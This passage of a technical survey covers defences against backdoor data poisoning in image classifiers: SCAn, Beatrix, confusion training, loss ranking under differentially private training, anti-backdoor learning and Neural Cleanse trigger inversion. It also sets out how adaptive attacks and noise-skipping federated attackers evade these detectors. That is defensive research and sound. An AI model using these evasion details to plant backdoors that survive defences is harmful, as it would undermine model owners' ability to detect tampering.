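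For each class, SCAn compares two explanations of the activations: a single group with centre $\mu$, or two groups with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. An iterative procedure assigns each image $i$ to a group $g(i)$. The likelihood-ratio statistic is then

$$J = \sum_i \Big[(h_i-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(h_i-\mu) - (h_i-\mu_{g(i)})^\top S^{-1}(h_i-\mu_{g(i)})\Big]$$

This measures how much closer the images lie to two centres than to one. 2-means uses much the same criterion, but without the $S^{-1}$, which whitens the distances. Since even a clean class fits two centres somewhat better than one, SCAn flags a class only if its $J$ is far above the median for all classes.

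Tang and colleagues first tested SCAn with trusted images equal to 10% of the dataset, and found that 0.3% was enough. SCAn tolerated poison in up to 17% of the trusted images. Tang and colleagues also compared SCAn with activation clustering at thresholds that caught 95% of the classes poisoned by TaCT. On GTSRB, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes and activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5%. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 0% and 21.1%.

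These tests used a lot of poison. GTSRB has 39,209 training images in 43 classes, or about 900 per class on average, so the 800 attack images would make up nearly half of an average target class. On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 attack images made up a sixth of the target class. The assumption that classes vary in the same way is also more plausible for traffic signs or faces than for CIFAR-10, where birds and trucks probably vary differently.

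### Beatrix: which features occur together

Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn all depend on a difference between the average activations of clean and poisoned images. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* argues that this difference becomes unreliable when each poisoned image has its own trigger, and proposes a detector that also uses correlations.

Suppose two features are each active in half of the images, both clean and poisoned. In clean images they are always active together, and in poisoned images never. The averages are identical, but the product of the two features is positive in half of the clean images and always zero in the poisoned ones. Beatrix computes such products for every pair of features. It takes a layer with $n$ feature maps, grids that record how strongly each feature appears at each of $m$ positions in the image, and arranges them in an $n \times m$ matrix $A$. The Gram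 matrix and its higher-order versions are

$$G = AA^\top, \qquad G^{p} = \big(A^{p}(A^{p})^\top\big)^{1/p}$$

where the powers apply to each entry separately. An entry of $G$ is large if two features are strong in the same places, and higher values of $p$ give more weight to the strongest activations. Orders 1 to 4 worked about as well as orders 1 to 9.

The defender computes these numbers for trusted images of each class and records the median and the typical deviation from it. Beatrix flags a new image if many of its numbers fall far outside the normal range for the class the network assigns it. It can check images as they reach a running network and identify poisoned classes from a collection of images. It used 30 trusted images per class and still worked when 5 of the 30 were poisoned. Eight trusted images per class were enough to identify the target class.

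The main test of Beatrix used Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, in which the trigger varies from image to image, with triggers on about 10% of the training images. On GTSRB, Beatrix identified target classes with an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for SCAn and 11.1% for activation clustering. The scores were much closer with ordinary fixed triggers, at 96.8% for Beatrix, 96.2% for SCAn and 92.5% for activation clustering, so Beatrix's advantage is mostly limited to triggers that vary.

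When Beatrix checked individual CIFAR-10 images for input-aware triggers, it caught 99.0% of the triggered images, and 95.4% of the images it flagged had triggers. But half of the test images had triggers. If only one in a hundred did, about 17% of the flagged images would have them.

### Confusion training and ASSET: making the network reveal the poison

All the methods so far train a network in the usual way and rely on the backdoor leaving a visible trace. But an attacker who has only contributed data can't control how the network is trained, so the defender can train it differently. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, train a network to be bad at everything except the backdoor.

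Their method, confusion training, starts with a network trained on the suspect data. It then continues training on two batches at a time, one from the suspect data and one of trusted images with random wrong labels. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is

$$\ell = \frac{\ell_{\text{suspect}} + (\lambda-1)\,\ell_{\text{confusion}}}{\lambda}$$

with $\lambda$ above 2, so that the wrong labels count for more. The method draws new wrong labels at every step to stop the network from memorising them. The network gradually loses the connection between the appearance of a bird and the label "bird". The wrongly labelled images don't contain the trigger, however, so the connection between the trigger and the target class survives.

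The defender then flags every training image whose label the network still predicts correctly, since a correct prediction is now a sign of poison. The method also works for clean-label attacks, because the network can still learn from the trigger even when the label is right. The defender repeats the process several times, each time dropping the images that the network fits worst, so that the proportion of poison in the remaining set rises. To limit false alarms, the final check covers only classes that appear to contain two groups.

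Qi and colleagues tested confusion training against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 9 on GTSRB, using the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well. In every case, it caught at least 94.2% of the poison on average and falsely flagged at most 3.5% of clean images. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time. The table compares confusion training with SCAn and SPECTRE on some of the harder attacks. In two of these, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, which the same group designed to evade activation-based detectors, some of the triggered images keep their correct labels.

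| Attack and dataset | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adap-Patch, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
| Adap-Blend, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 93.1% | 0% | 99.6% |
| TaCT, GTSRB | 100% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Adap-Patch, GTSRB | 0% | 0% | 94.2% |
| Adap-Blend, GTSRB | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |

On CIFAR-10, SCAn missed all the poison from TaCT, the attack it was built to detect. SPECTRE did well on CIFAR-10 but failed completely in all four of these tests on GTSRB. Spectral signatures caught from 1% to 100% of the poison across the full set of attacks. Qi and colleagues attribute these uneven results to the activations, because the same attack can produce well-separated groups on one dataset and overlapping groups on another.

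In further tests on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% of the whole set, confusion training caught nearly all the poison in most cases. It caught somewhat less of the poison from the two adaptive attacks when the rate was 0.1%.

The method needs a set of trusted images, though they don't have to be labeled. The main tests on CIFAR-10 used 2,000. With only 250, the method still caught at least 84.3% of the poison, but false alarms rose to as much as 21.4% of the clean images. Even then, the retrained networks stayed above 91% accuracy. The method was stable with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which Qi and colleagues attribute to those networks being harder to train.

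*ASSET* (2023) describes another method that intervenes in training to separate poisoned from clean data, and compares it with confusion training, among others. Its tests cover dirty-label attacks that poison 1% to 10% of the training set and clean-label attacks that poison 1% or less, including Narcissus at 0.05%, or 25 images on CIFAR-10.

### What all of them assume

Each method works only if the network processes poisoned images differently from clean images with the same label. For spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn, the difference has to appear in the average activations, while Beatrix can also detect a difference in how features occur together. Confusion training works only if it can remove the network's ability to recognize ordinary classes, such as birds, without removing its response to the trigger.

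An attacker can shrink some of these differences, but the attack often becomes less reliable. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured ten attacks on four image datasets. Patches and blended images left clearly separated activations, while Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend left much less separation. But with 0.3% of the training set poisoned, Adap-Patch worked on 92.2% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and on less than 3% on each of the other datasets. Adap-Blend was more reliable, with success rates above 80% on three of the four datasets.

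The methods also need a standard for what clean images look like. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE get it from the class itself, so most of the class has to be clean. SCAn, Beatrix and confusion training get it from a set of trusted images. SCAn and Beatrix tolerated some poison in this set, but an attacker who can tamper with it could weaken all three methods. Confusion training, for example, gives the trusted images random labels, so if some of them contained the trigger, the network would start to forget the backdoor that the defender is trying to expose.

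## Does training with differential privacy expose poisoned examples?

Differentially private training limits how much a network can learn from any single example, in the hope that the network will learn the ordinary classes but not the trigger. This is the reverse of confusion training, which makes a network forget the ordinary classes so that only the backdoor is left. If a stop sign with a sticker were labelled as a speed limit, the differentially private network would ideally still recognise it as a stop sign, so the label would look wrong.

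### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee meant to protect people whose records are in a dataset. A randomised algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $M$ is the whole training procedure and its result is the trained network. If we ignore $\delta$, a small allowance for failure, one record can make a given result at most 11% more likely when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and at most 2.7 times as likely when $\varepsilon = 1$. When $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit is about 22,000 times as likely, which rules out very little.

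The guarantee also weakens quickly for groups of records. If two datasets differ in $k$ records, the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With 600 poisoned images and $\varepsilon = 1$, the factor is $e^{600}$, which is too large to limit anything in practice.

The usual way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples and computes a gradient $g_i$ for each one, the change in the weights that would raise that example's loss fastest. It then moves the weights in the opposite direction to the average gradient. DP-SGD first shortens (clips) every gradient that is longer than a bound $C$, and then adds random noise to the sum:

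$$\tilde g = \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \,\min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

After clipping, no example can contribute more than $C$ to the sum, and the noise hides that contribution. A larger noise scale $\sigma$ gives a smaller $\varepsilon$. With $\sigma = 0$, the algorithm only clips and provides no privacy guarantee.

### Ranking the training images by loss

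Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy*, proposed training with differential privacy to find poisoned examples. This training limits how much the network can depend on any one example, so the network should underfit rare ones. Suppose it has learned the digits but not the trigger, and the training set contains a 3 with the trigger, labelled "4". The network might give "4" a probability of 0.001. The image's loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, or 6.9. An ordinary 3 to which the network gives a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. The defender computes the loss of every training image and flags those with the highest. The defender needs control of the training, but no trusted images.

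Du and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem. Let $h^*$ be the model with the lowest expected loss on clean data, and scale all losses to lie between 0 and 1. An outlier is an example whose loss under $h^*$ exceeds the average clean loss by at least $T$. Let $\xi$ be a limit on how far the private algorithm's expected loss on any example can differ from that of $h^*$. If the training set has $n$ clean examples and $c$ outliers, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$

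$$L_{\text{outlier}} - L_{\text{clean}} \ge T - 2\left(\xi + \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}}\,\big(e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta\big) + e^{c\varepsilon} - 1 + c\,e^{c\varepsilon}\delta\right)$$

where the left side is the trained model's expected loss on an outlier minus its expected loss on clean data. In words, an outlier's extra loss is at least what it would be under the best model, minus penalties for imperfect training, for chance variation in the clean sample and for the influence of the outliers themselves. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the last two penalties but requires more noise, which makes $\xi$ larger. More outliers call for a smaller $\varepsilon$.

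The bound is far too weak to explain what happens in practice. With $n = 60{,}000$, $c = 600$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, it is positive only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00048, even under the most favourable assumptions, $T = 1$ and $\xi = 0$. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the bound is $-1.3$, which is uninformative because the difference between two losses that lie between 0 and 1 is always at least $-1$. Even with a single outlier, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.0015 for the bound to be positive.

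No usable amount of noise gives such a small $\varepsilon$. By the standard formula that Du and colleagues cite for adding noise to a single result, $\varepsilon = 0.00048$ would require a $\sigma$ of about 10,000 when $C = 1$. DP-SGD uses random batches and repeats the step thousands of times, so the exact requirement is different, but it would still be in the thousands. The backdoor experiments used $\sigma$ values of at most 0.5, and in another experiment by Du and colleagues, the models no longer trained properly at $\sigma = 50$. So the theorem describes a plausible trade-off but doesn't explain the results.

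### The MNIST results

For the backdoor experiments, Du and colleagues poisoned MNIST much as in the activation clustering tests, inverting four pixels in each poisoned image and labeling it as the next digit. They trained a small convolutional network on the whole set and ranked the training images by loss. The table's figures are all percentages, so a perfect AUPR is 100.

| Training | AUPR, 0.5% poison | AUPR, 1% poison | AUPR, 5% poison | Attack success, 0.5% | Attack success, 1% | Attack success, 5% |
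|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.01 | 27.02 | 14.85 | 47.85 | 97.12 | 98.10 |
| Clipping only ($\sigma = 0$) | 91.22 | 92.11 | 95.33 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Clipping, $\sigma = 0.005$ | 92.64 | 94.04 | 94.76 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Clipping, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 90.76 | 95.11 | 95.09 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Clipping, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 92.16 | 94.85 | 95.33 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

With 1% of the training set poisoned, clipping alone raised AUPR from 27.02 to 92.11, and adding the best amount of noise raised it only to 95.11. With 5% poisoned, adding noise gave no further improvement. Clipping also cut the attack's success rate at 1% poison from 97.12% to 0.35%, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.95% to 97.84%. Clipping without noise provides no privacy, so most of the benefit can't come from differential privacy.

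Clipping could reduce the influence of poisoned images relative to clean ones. Suppose a batch of 200 images contains two poisoned ones, each with a gradient of length 10 in the same direction. Their gradients add up to a length of 20. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of $C = 1$ reduces that total to 2, while clean images' gradients shorter than 1 stay the same.

Loss ranking with an ordinary network works less well as poison becomes more common, whereas activation clustering tends to miss rare poison. The network learns common poison better, so its loss on the poison falls. AUPR drops from 73.01 to 14.85 as the poisoning rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, but clipping prevented this drop.

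However, this was probably an easy test for the method. MNIST digits are simple and uniform, so nearly all clean images reach a very low loss. The trigger's target label also depends on the digit, so a 3 becomes a 4 but a 7 becomes an 8. At 1% poison, the training set has only about 60 examples of each of the ten rules. In an attack with one target class, all 600 poisoned images would follow the same rule, which should be easier to learn.

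Noise mattered more in the experiments on ordinary outliers. Du and colleagues mixed pictures of letters into MNIST and trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, which should reconstruct the letters less accurately than the digits. When letters made up 10% of the training set, ranking by reconstruction error gave an AUPR of 72.16 with ordinary training, 77.80 with clipping alone and 97.07 with noise added at $\sigma = 10$. At 0.5% letters, clipping alone raised AUPR from 92.12 to 98.30, and the best noise setting raised it only slightly further, to 98.51. The most helpful amount of noise therefore increased with the number of outliers, as the theorem suggests.

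Du and colleagues report that an epoch of training with DP-SGD could take up to 80 times as long as an epoch of ordinary training. DP-SGD is slower because it needs a separate gradient for every example instead of only the average. Clipping without noise also needs these separate gradients.

### Is it privacy or clipping that helps?

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the gradients of poisoned examples were larger on average than those of clean examples and pointed in different directions. They call any defence that reduces these differences "gradient shaping", and they tested DP-SGD as an example, often with too little noise for meaningful privacy.

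In one experiment, a network trained on pictures of clothing was trained further on data in which 1% of the images had a white square and the label "coat". At first, the gradients of these images were much larger than those of clean images. As the network learned the trigger, the ratio of poisoned to clean gradient size fell towards zero. Clipping can therefore have most of its effect early, before the network has learned the backdoor.

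The attacks in these experiments had no trigger, but they show the limits of clipping. In one, the attacker adds poisoned records to a set of shopping records to get a particular test record misclassified. With a single poisoned record, the attack succeeded 46.58% of the time under ordinary training and 9.33% with tight clipping. When the attacker could add several, it succeeded at least 94.67% of the time even with clipping. The attacker needed more poison, an average of 5.43 records with the tightest clipping compared with 1.08 with the loosest, but could still succeed because many short gradients in the same direction add up to a long one. Heavy noise cut the success rate to 7.14%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

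A backdoor attack normally uses many examples with the same trigger, so the second result is more relevant. It makes the MNIST result at 5% poison rather surprising, because a batch of 200 would have contained about ten poisoned images and clipping still kept attack success at 0.30%. Clipping may have worked partly because the network had to learn ten different rules.

In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) tried to separate the effects of privacy and clipping. They trained a logistic regression model to distinguish 3s from 5s, using a private method that adds noise to the function being minimised and does not clip gradients. The attacker replaced five training images with mislabelled copies of one test image. On their scale, 0 means the defence undoes the attack completely and 1 means it has no effect. The median score worsened as privacy increased,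 from 9.23 at $\varepsilon = 2$ to 16.52 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 27.28 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

These scores include the damage the noise does by itself, so they don't show that the poison had ten or twenty times as much influence. Oprea and Jagielski argue that this damage still matters because the image is misclassified either way. Clipping without noise did better, but not reliably. It beat ordinary training in 45% to 60% of cases at three settings, and its median score at the tightest setting was 5.67. They conclude that earlier successes probably came from clipping, not from privacy.

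In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved that private learners resist poisoning when the attacker controls only a few examples. If the attacker wants to reduce a positive objective, $k$ poisoned examples can't bring its expected value below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times the original. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and five poisoned examples, the bound still allows a reduction to 0.7% of the original value. In their experiments, private learners resisted attacks better than the bound guarantees, but attacks with enough poisoned examples succeeded.

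Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, found the same gap with actual backdoors. They took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained its final layers on CIFAR-10, with a small patch on some images of one class and another class as the target. When 10% of the source class carried the patch, DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 2$ kept attack success to at most 1%, with a clean accuracy of 88.67%, compared with 91.24% for an undefended network in their main setup. But 10% of a CIFAR-10 class is 500 images, and for that many the guarantee allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of $e^{1000}$. So even when $\varepsilon$ is meaningful and the backdoor fails, the guarantee may not explain the failure.

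The result also depended heavily on the optimiser, the learning rate and the clipping bound, which may be why earlier studies disagreed. With a low learning rate, heavy noise and tight clipping, the attack could succeed more often. Razmi and colleagues suspect that under these settings the network barely learned the normal images but still learned the trigger, which looks the same every time. Such a network would be useless for loss ranking, because the poisoned images would have a low loss and many clean images a high loss.

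They also tested label privacy, a weaker guarantee that protects only the labels. An algorithm can provide it by adding noise to the labels instead of the gradients, which should weaken the link between a trigger and its target class. One such algorithm, ALIBI, kept attack success to at most 1%. Its accuracy was 89.53%, slightly better than DP-SGD's, and it trained in 59 seconds, compared with 140 for DP-SGD. Another, LP-2ST, reached only 79.9% accuracy. When half of the source class carried the patch, 39% of attacks still succeeded against LP-2ST at $\varepsilon = 1$.

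The best defence against that stronger attack was PATE, which trains many "teacher" networks on separate parts of the data and uses their votes to label images for a "student" network. It worked best with no noise, and therefore no differential privacy guarantee, provided that the student learned only from images on which enough teachers agreed.

### Attacks that noise does not stop

An attacker can also design poison to withstand training with differential privacy. The attack in *Witches' Brew* (2020) makes small changes to correctly labelled images so that their gradients push the network towards misclassifying a chosen test image. The defender had to add so much noise to get the attack's success rate below 15% on CIFAR-10 that validation accuracy fell by more than 20%.

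In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send only gradients to a central server. Each participant clips its gradient and adds noise before sending it, so the defence depends on attackers doing the same. *Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Qi, Wang and Huang, 2024) simulated 100 participants, 15 of them malicious. When the malicious participants added noise like everyone else, attack success fell from 99.8% to 14.5% on MNIST and from 96.4% to 16.8% on CIFAR-10. When they left out the noise and enlarged their gradients to match the length of the noisy ones, attack success rose to 99.8% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure overstates the attack, because an owner would immediately notice that accuracy on clean images was 10.0%, which is what a network would score if it put every picture in the target class.

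Filters that discard unusual gradients can make matters worse in this setting, because the honest gradients contain heavy noise and the malicious ones don't, so the honest ones may look like the outliers. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) reports that attackers who skipped the noise reached almost 100% success if the server had no further defence. Attackers who added the noise did much worse, but existing defences then reduced their success only slightly further.

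Recent work has mostly used private training to suppress backdoors or to prove limits on them. *Amulet* (2025) reports that DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 1$ suppressed a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter model when few examples were poisoned, and lowered accuracy by at most 7.6 points. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines DP-SGD with random noise on the test image. For some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, this method can prove that limited changes to both the training set and the image would not change the prediction, but it does not identify poisoned examples.

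### Rare but honest examples

Clipping and noise do not separate malicious examples from merely unusual ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had found that private training reduces accuracy most for under-represented classes and groups, and Du and colleagues write that their own method "exploited the same phenomenon". A photograph of a snow-covered stop sign could therefore have a high loss for much the same reason as a mislabelled photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it.

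Oprea and Jagielski measured this side effect, which they call friendly fire, on training sets without poison. Private training had a 28% chance of raising the loss on the median MNIST test image by more than 0.1 at $\varepsilon = 1$, and a 37% chance at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. With clipping alone, the median chance of an increase of even 0.01 was zero at three of the four settings and 3% at the other, although a quarter of the images did much worse at some settings. They also found that the images a single poisoned example affected most were usually those that private models most often got wrong. On MNIST, the correlation between poisoning error and private accuracy was $-0.83$.

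A defender who ranks images by loss will therefore get false alarms. If 1% of a training set is poisoned and another 1% consists of clean images with equally high losses, half of the flags will be wrong, even if every other clean image scores low. MNIST has few such clean images, so an AUPR above 90 on it is weak evidence that the method would work on street photographs, in which some signs are rare, damaged or badly lit. A person could often tell poisoned images from rare clean ones, since the snow-covered stop sign has the right label. Automatic deletion would remove both, so the network would be retrained without the examples that help it most with unusual cases.

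### When a low loss is the warning sign

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) look for poison at the opposite end of the ranking, among the examples with the lowest loss. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and trained networks in the ordinary way. For all nine attacks, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. Triggers are easier to learn because each is a simple cue that always goes with the same label, whereas birds and trucks vary in appearance.

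Training normally for a while and then picking the images with the lowest loss does not reliably find the poisoned ones, because many clean images soon have a low loss too. Li and colleagues tried this with a BadNets trigger on 10% of the images, taking the 1% with the lowest loss after 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, only 26% of these were poisoned, compared with 10% for a random choice. The figure was 21% on a subset of ImageNet and 89% on German traffic signs.

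Their solution is to stop the clean images from reaching a low loss. For the first 20 epochs, training minimises

$$\ell' = \operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell$$

where $\ell$ is an image's usual loss and $\gamma$ is a threshold, by default 0.5. Above the threshold, training lowers the loss as usual. Below it the sign flips, so training pushes the loss back up. Clean images get stuck around 0.5, while poisoned images drop past the threshold because the network learns them so quickly. With this change, all of the selected images were poisoned on all three datasets.

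Li and colleagues deliberately keep the selection small. On CIFAR-10 it contains 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images, so deleting it and retraining from scratch left attack success at 100%. Instead, they use the selected images to remove the backdoor. After 60 epochs of normal training on the full set, they raise the loss on the selected images for the last 20 epochs, which breaks the link between trigger and target class. Attack success with the BadNets trigger fell to 3.04%.

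Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method cut the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than without the defence. The method was less effective against the Blend attack, which still had a success rate of 16.23%, and against triggers that vary from image to image, at 18.46%. Li and colleagues suggest that a blended trigger can resemble a natural background. When only 1% of the images were poisoned, the success rate was 3.01% for BadNets and 8.58% for Blend. The method selects and unlearns 1% of the training images even when none are poisoned, but this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89.12% to 88.41%.

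Du and colleagues look for a high loss and Li and colleagues for a low one because only Li's networks have learned the trigger. A network that has learned the trigger confidently predicts the attacker's label for a poisoned image, so the loss is low. Otherwise, it classifies the image by its real content, and the wrong label gives a high loss. Networks learn the trigger in ordinary training with 10% poison and one target class. Clipping prevented this on MNIST, where the backdoor worked on less than 0.5% of test images.

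A network can learn a backdoor well and still usually have a higher loss on poisoned images than on clean ones. Du and colleagues' ordinary network, trained with 1% poison, had an attack success rate of 97.12%, yet ranking by high loss still gave an AUROC of 95.23. The loss on the poisoned digits was low enough for the attack to work, but the clean digits were even easier to learn. Whether poisoned images have the higher or lower loss therefore depends on how hard the clean images are to learn as well as on the trigger. The amount of poison matters too, since Li and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images falls faster at higher poisoning rates. They note that an earlier study by Shen and Sanghavi, in which networks were at first more accurate on clean examples, covered only simple BadNets attacks. But Li and colleagues' own BadNets test showed the rapid fall in loss, so the type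 of trigger can't fully explain the different results.

Clean-label attacks are a particular problem for Du and colleagues' version. A correctly labelled bird usually has a low loss whether or not the network has learned the trigger, so it isn't an outlier under their theorem. It might be one if the attack makes the bird's natural features hard to use, because a network without the backdoor could then have a high loss on the image. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) flags clean-label poison by its unusually low loss in a normally trained network. For poison with wrong labels, it uses CLIP, a network already trained on pictures and their captions, to flag images whose content doesn't match their label.

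## Can a hidden trigger be reconstructed from a finished model?

Trigger inversion requires only the finished network and usually a few clean images, whereas activation clustering and private training require the training data. The defender treats each class in turn as the possible target and searches for a small change that makes the network assign any picture to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the network probably has a backdoor. The search also produces a pattern that the defender can test on other pictures.

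### Neural Cleanse

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) developed the version of trigger reconstruction that many later methods build on. Pictures of other signs normally need large changes before an ordinary network classifies them all as speed-limit signs. If the network has a backdoor targeting that class, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change that works is no larger than the trigger.

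Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger with two grids. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the pattern replaces the original pixel:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For each candidate class $t$, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x} \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

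where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. A solid patch of four by four pixels has a mask size of 16. The first term falls as the network assigns more of the pictures to $t$, and the second falls as the mask shrinks. The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs, so that more than 99% of the pictures still end up in $t$. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

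The defender now has one mask size $s_t$ per class and needs to decide whether any of them is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index

$$a_t = \frac{|s_t - M|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

where $M$ is the median mask size and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance from $M$. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. A class counts as a backdoor target if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

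Suppose a network's ten classes have mask sizes of 14, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72 and 74. The median is 65. The distances from it are 51, 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and their median is 5. The index for the first class is $51/(1.4826 \times 5)$, or about 6.9, while the next smallest mask has an index of 0.9. The first class is only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation.

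Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They trained four themselves, adding a white square covering about 1% of the picture to 10% to 20% of the training images. The other two were face-recognition networks that came from the inventors of a different attack and had triggers covering 7% of the picture. The table's last column gives attack success after Wang and colleagues trained each network further to ignore the reconstructed trigger.

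| Network | Classes | Mask size, real trigger | Mask size, reconstructed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 97.4% | 0.1% |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 97.2% | 6.7% |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 97.0% | 6.1% |
| VGG faces, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 99.9% | 3.7% |
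| VGG faces, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 97.6% | 0.0% |

All six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The method always identified the right target class, but it also wrongly flagged 23 other classes in the YouTube network and one in the VGG network with the square trigger.

The reconstructed triggers did not always match the real ones. In the first four networks, the pattern appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the real trigger. In the two VGG networks, it appeared somewhere else, looked different and was less than a sixth of the real trigger's size. The search finds the smallest pattern that sets off the backdoor, which need not be the one the attacker chose. The mismatch hardly mattered for removing the backdoor. Further training on clean images alone left attack success above 93% in the first four networks, whereas training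 against the reconstructed trigger brought it below 7%.

The threshold of 2 is fairly loose when there are many classes. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the cutoff, or about 29 of the 1,283 YouTube classes. That is close to the 23 classes that the method wrongly flagged in the backdoored network, but it flagged none in the clean version. Under the same assumption, a clean network with ten classes would have about a one in five chance of at least one false flag.

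### What breaks the search

A large trigger makes the target class look normal. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on German traffic signs beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or about a fifth of the picture, the target's mask was no longer unusually small. The limit depends on how much of a picture the search has to change for a clean class. For MNIST the limit was 18% of the picture, and for the YouTube faces it was 39%.

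The outlier test can fail when many classes are targets. If five of the ten masks in the example had sizes from 14 to 18, the median would drop to 42 and the MAD would rise to 26.5, giving the smallest mask an index of only 0.7. In practice the test can fail with a smaller share of target classes, because clean masks vary more than in the example. On traffic signs, it became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The search still found small triggers for all the target classes, so a person looking at them might notice backdoors that the test missed.

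If several triggers lead to the same class, a single search tends to find only one. Wang and colleagues used nine triggers, each the same square in a different position. They needed three rounds of searching and retraining to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%.

Finding a source-specific backdoor requires a separate search for every pair of source and target classes. This worked in a test on MNIST, but the search time grows quickly with the number of classes. The ordinary search took 14.6 seconds per class on the YouTube network, or 5.2 hours in total, and could take up to 17 days on more complicated networks. At 14.6 seconds per pair, searching every pair in the YouTube network would take about nine months.

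A fixed mask and pattern also cannot reproduce some triggers, such as WaNet's warping or the changing triggers of the input-aware attack. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 networks with 5% of the training set poisoned. Neural Cleanse identified the backdoor and its target in 26% of runs for WaNet and 44% for the input-aware attack.

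### Making the search cheaper

Wang and colleagues' own shortcut was to stop every search early, then finish the searches only for the 100 most promising classes, plus 100 random ones for comparison. On the YouTube network, this cut the time from 5.2 to 1.3 hours and still found the target class. However, the shortcut relies on the target standing out early.

K-Arm, developed by a team in the TrojAI programme, avoids settling on a class too early by switching between classes. It optimises the trigger for one class for a short while, then chooses the next class based on how small each class's trigger is and how fast it is shrinking. The choice is partly random, so a class whose trigger is large at first can still be chosen later. In one TrojAI network, the real target's trigger remained larger than those of many other classes until the fifth round. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut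 scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and an older method, ABS.

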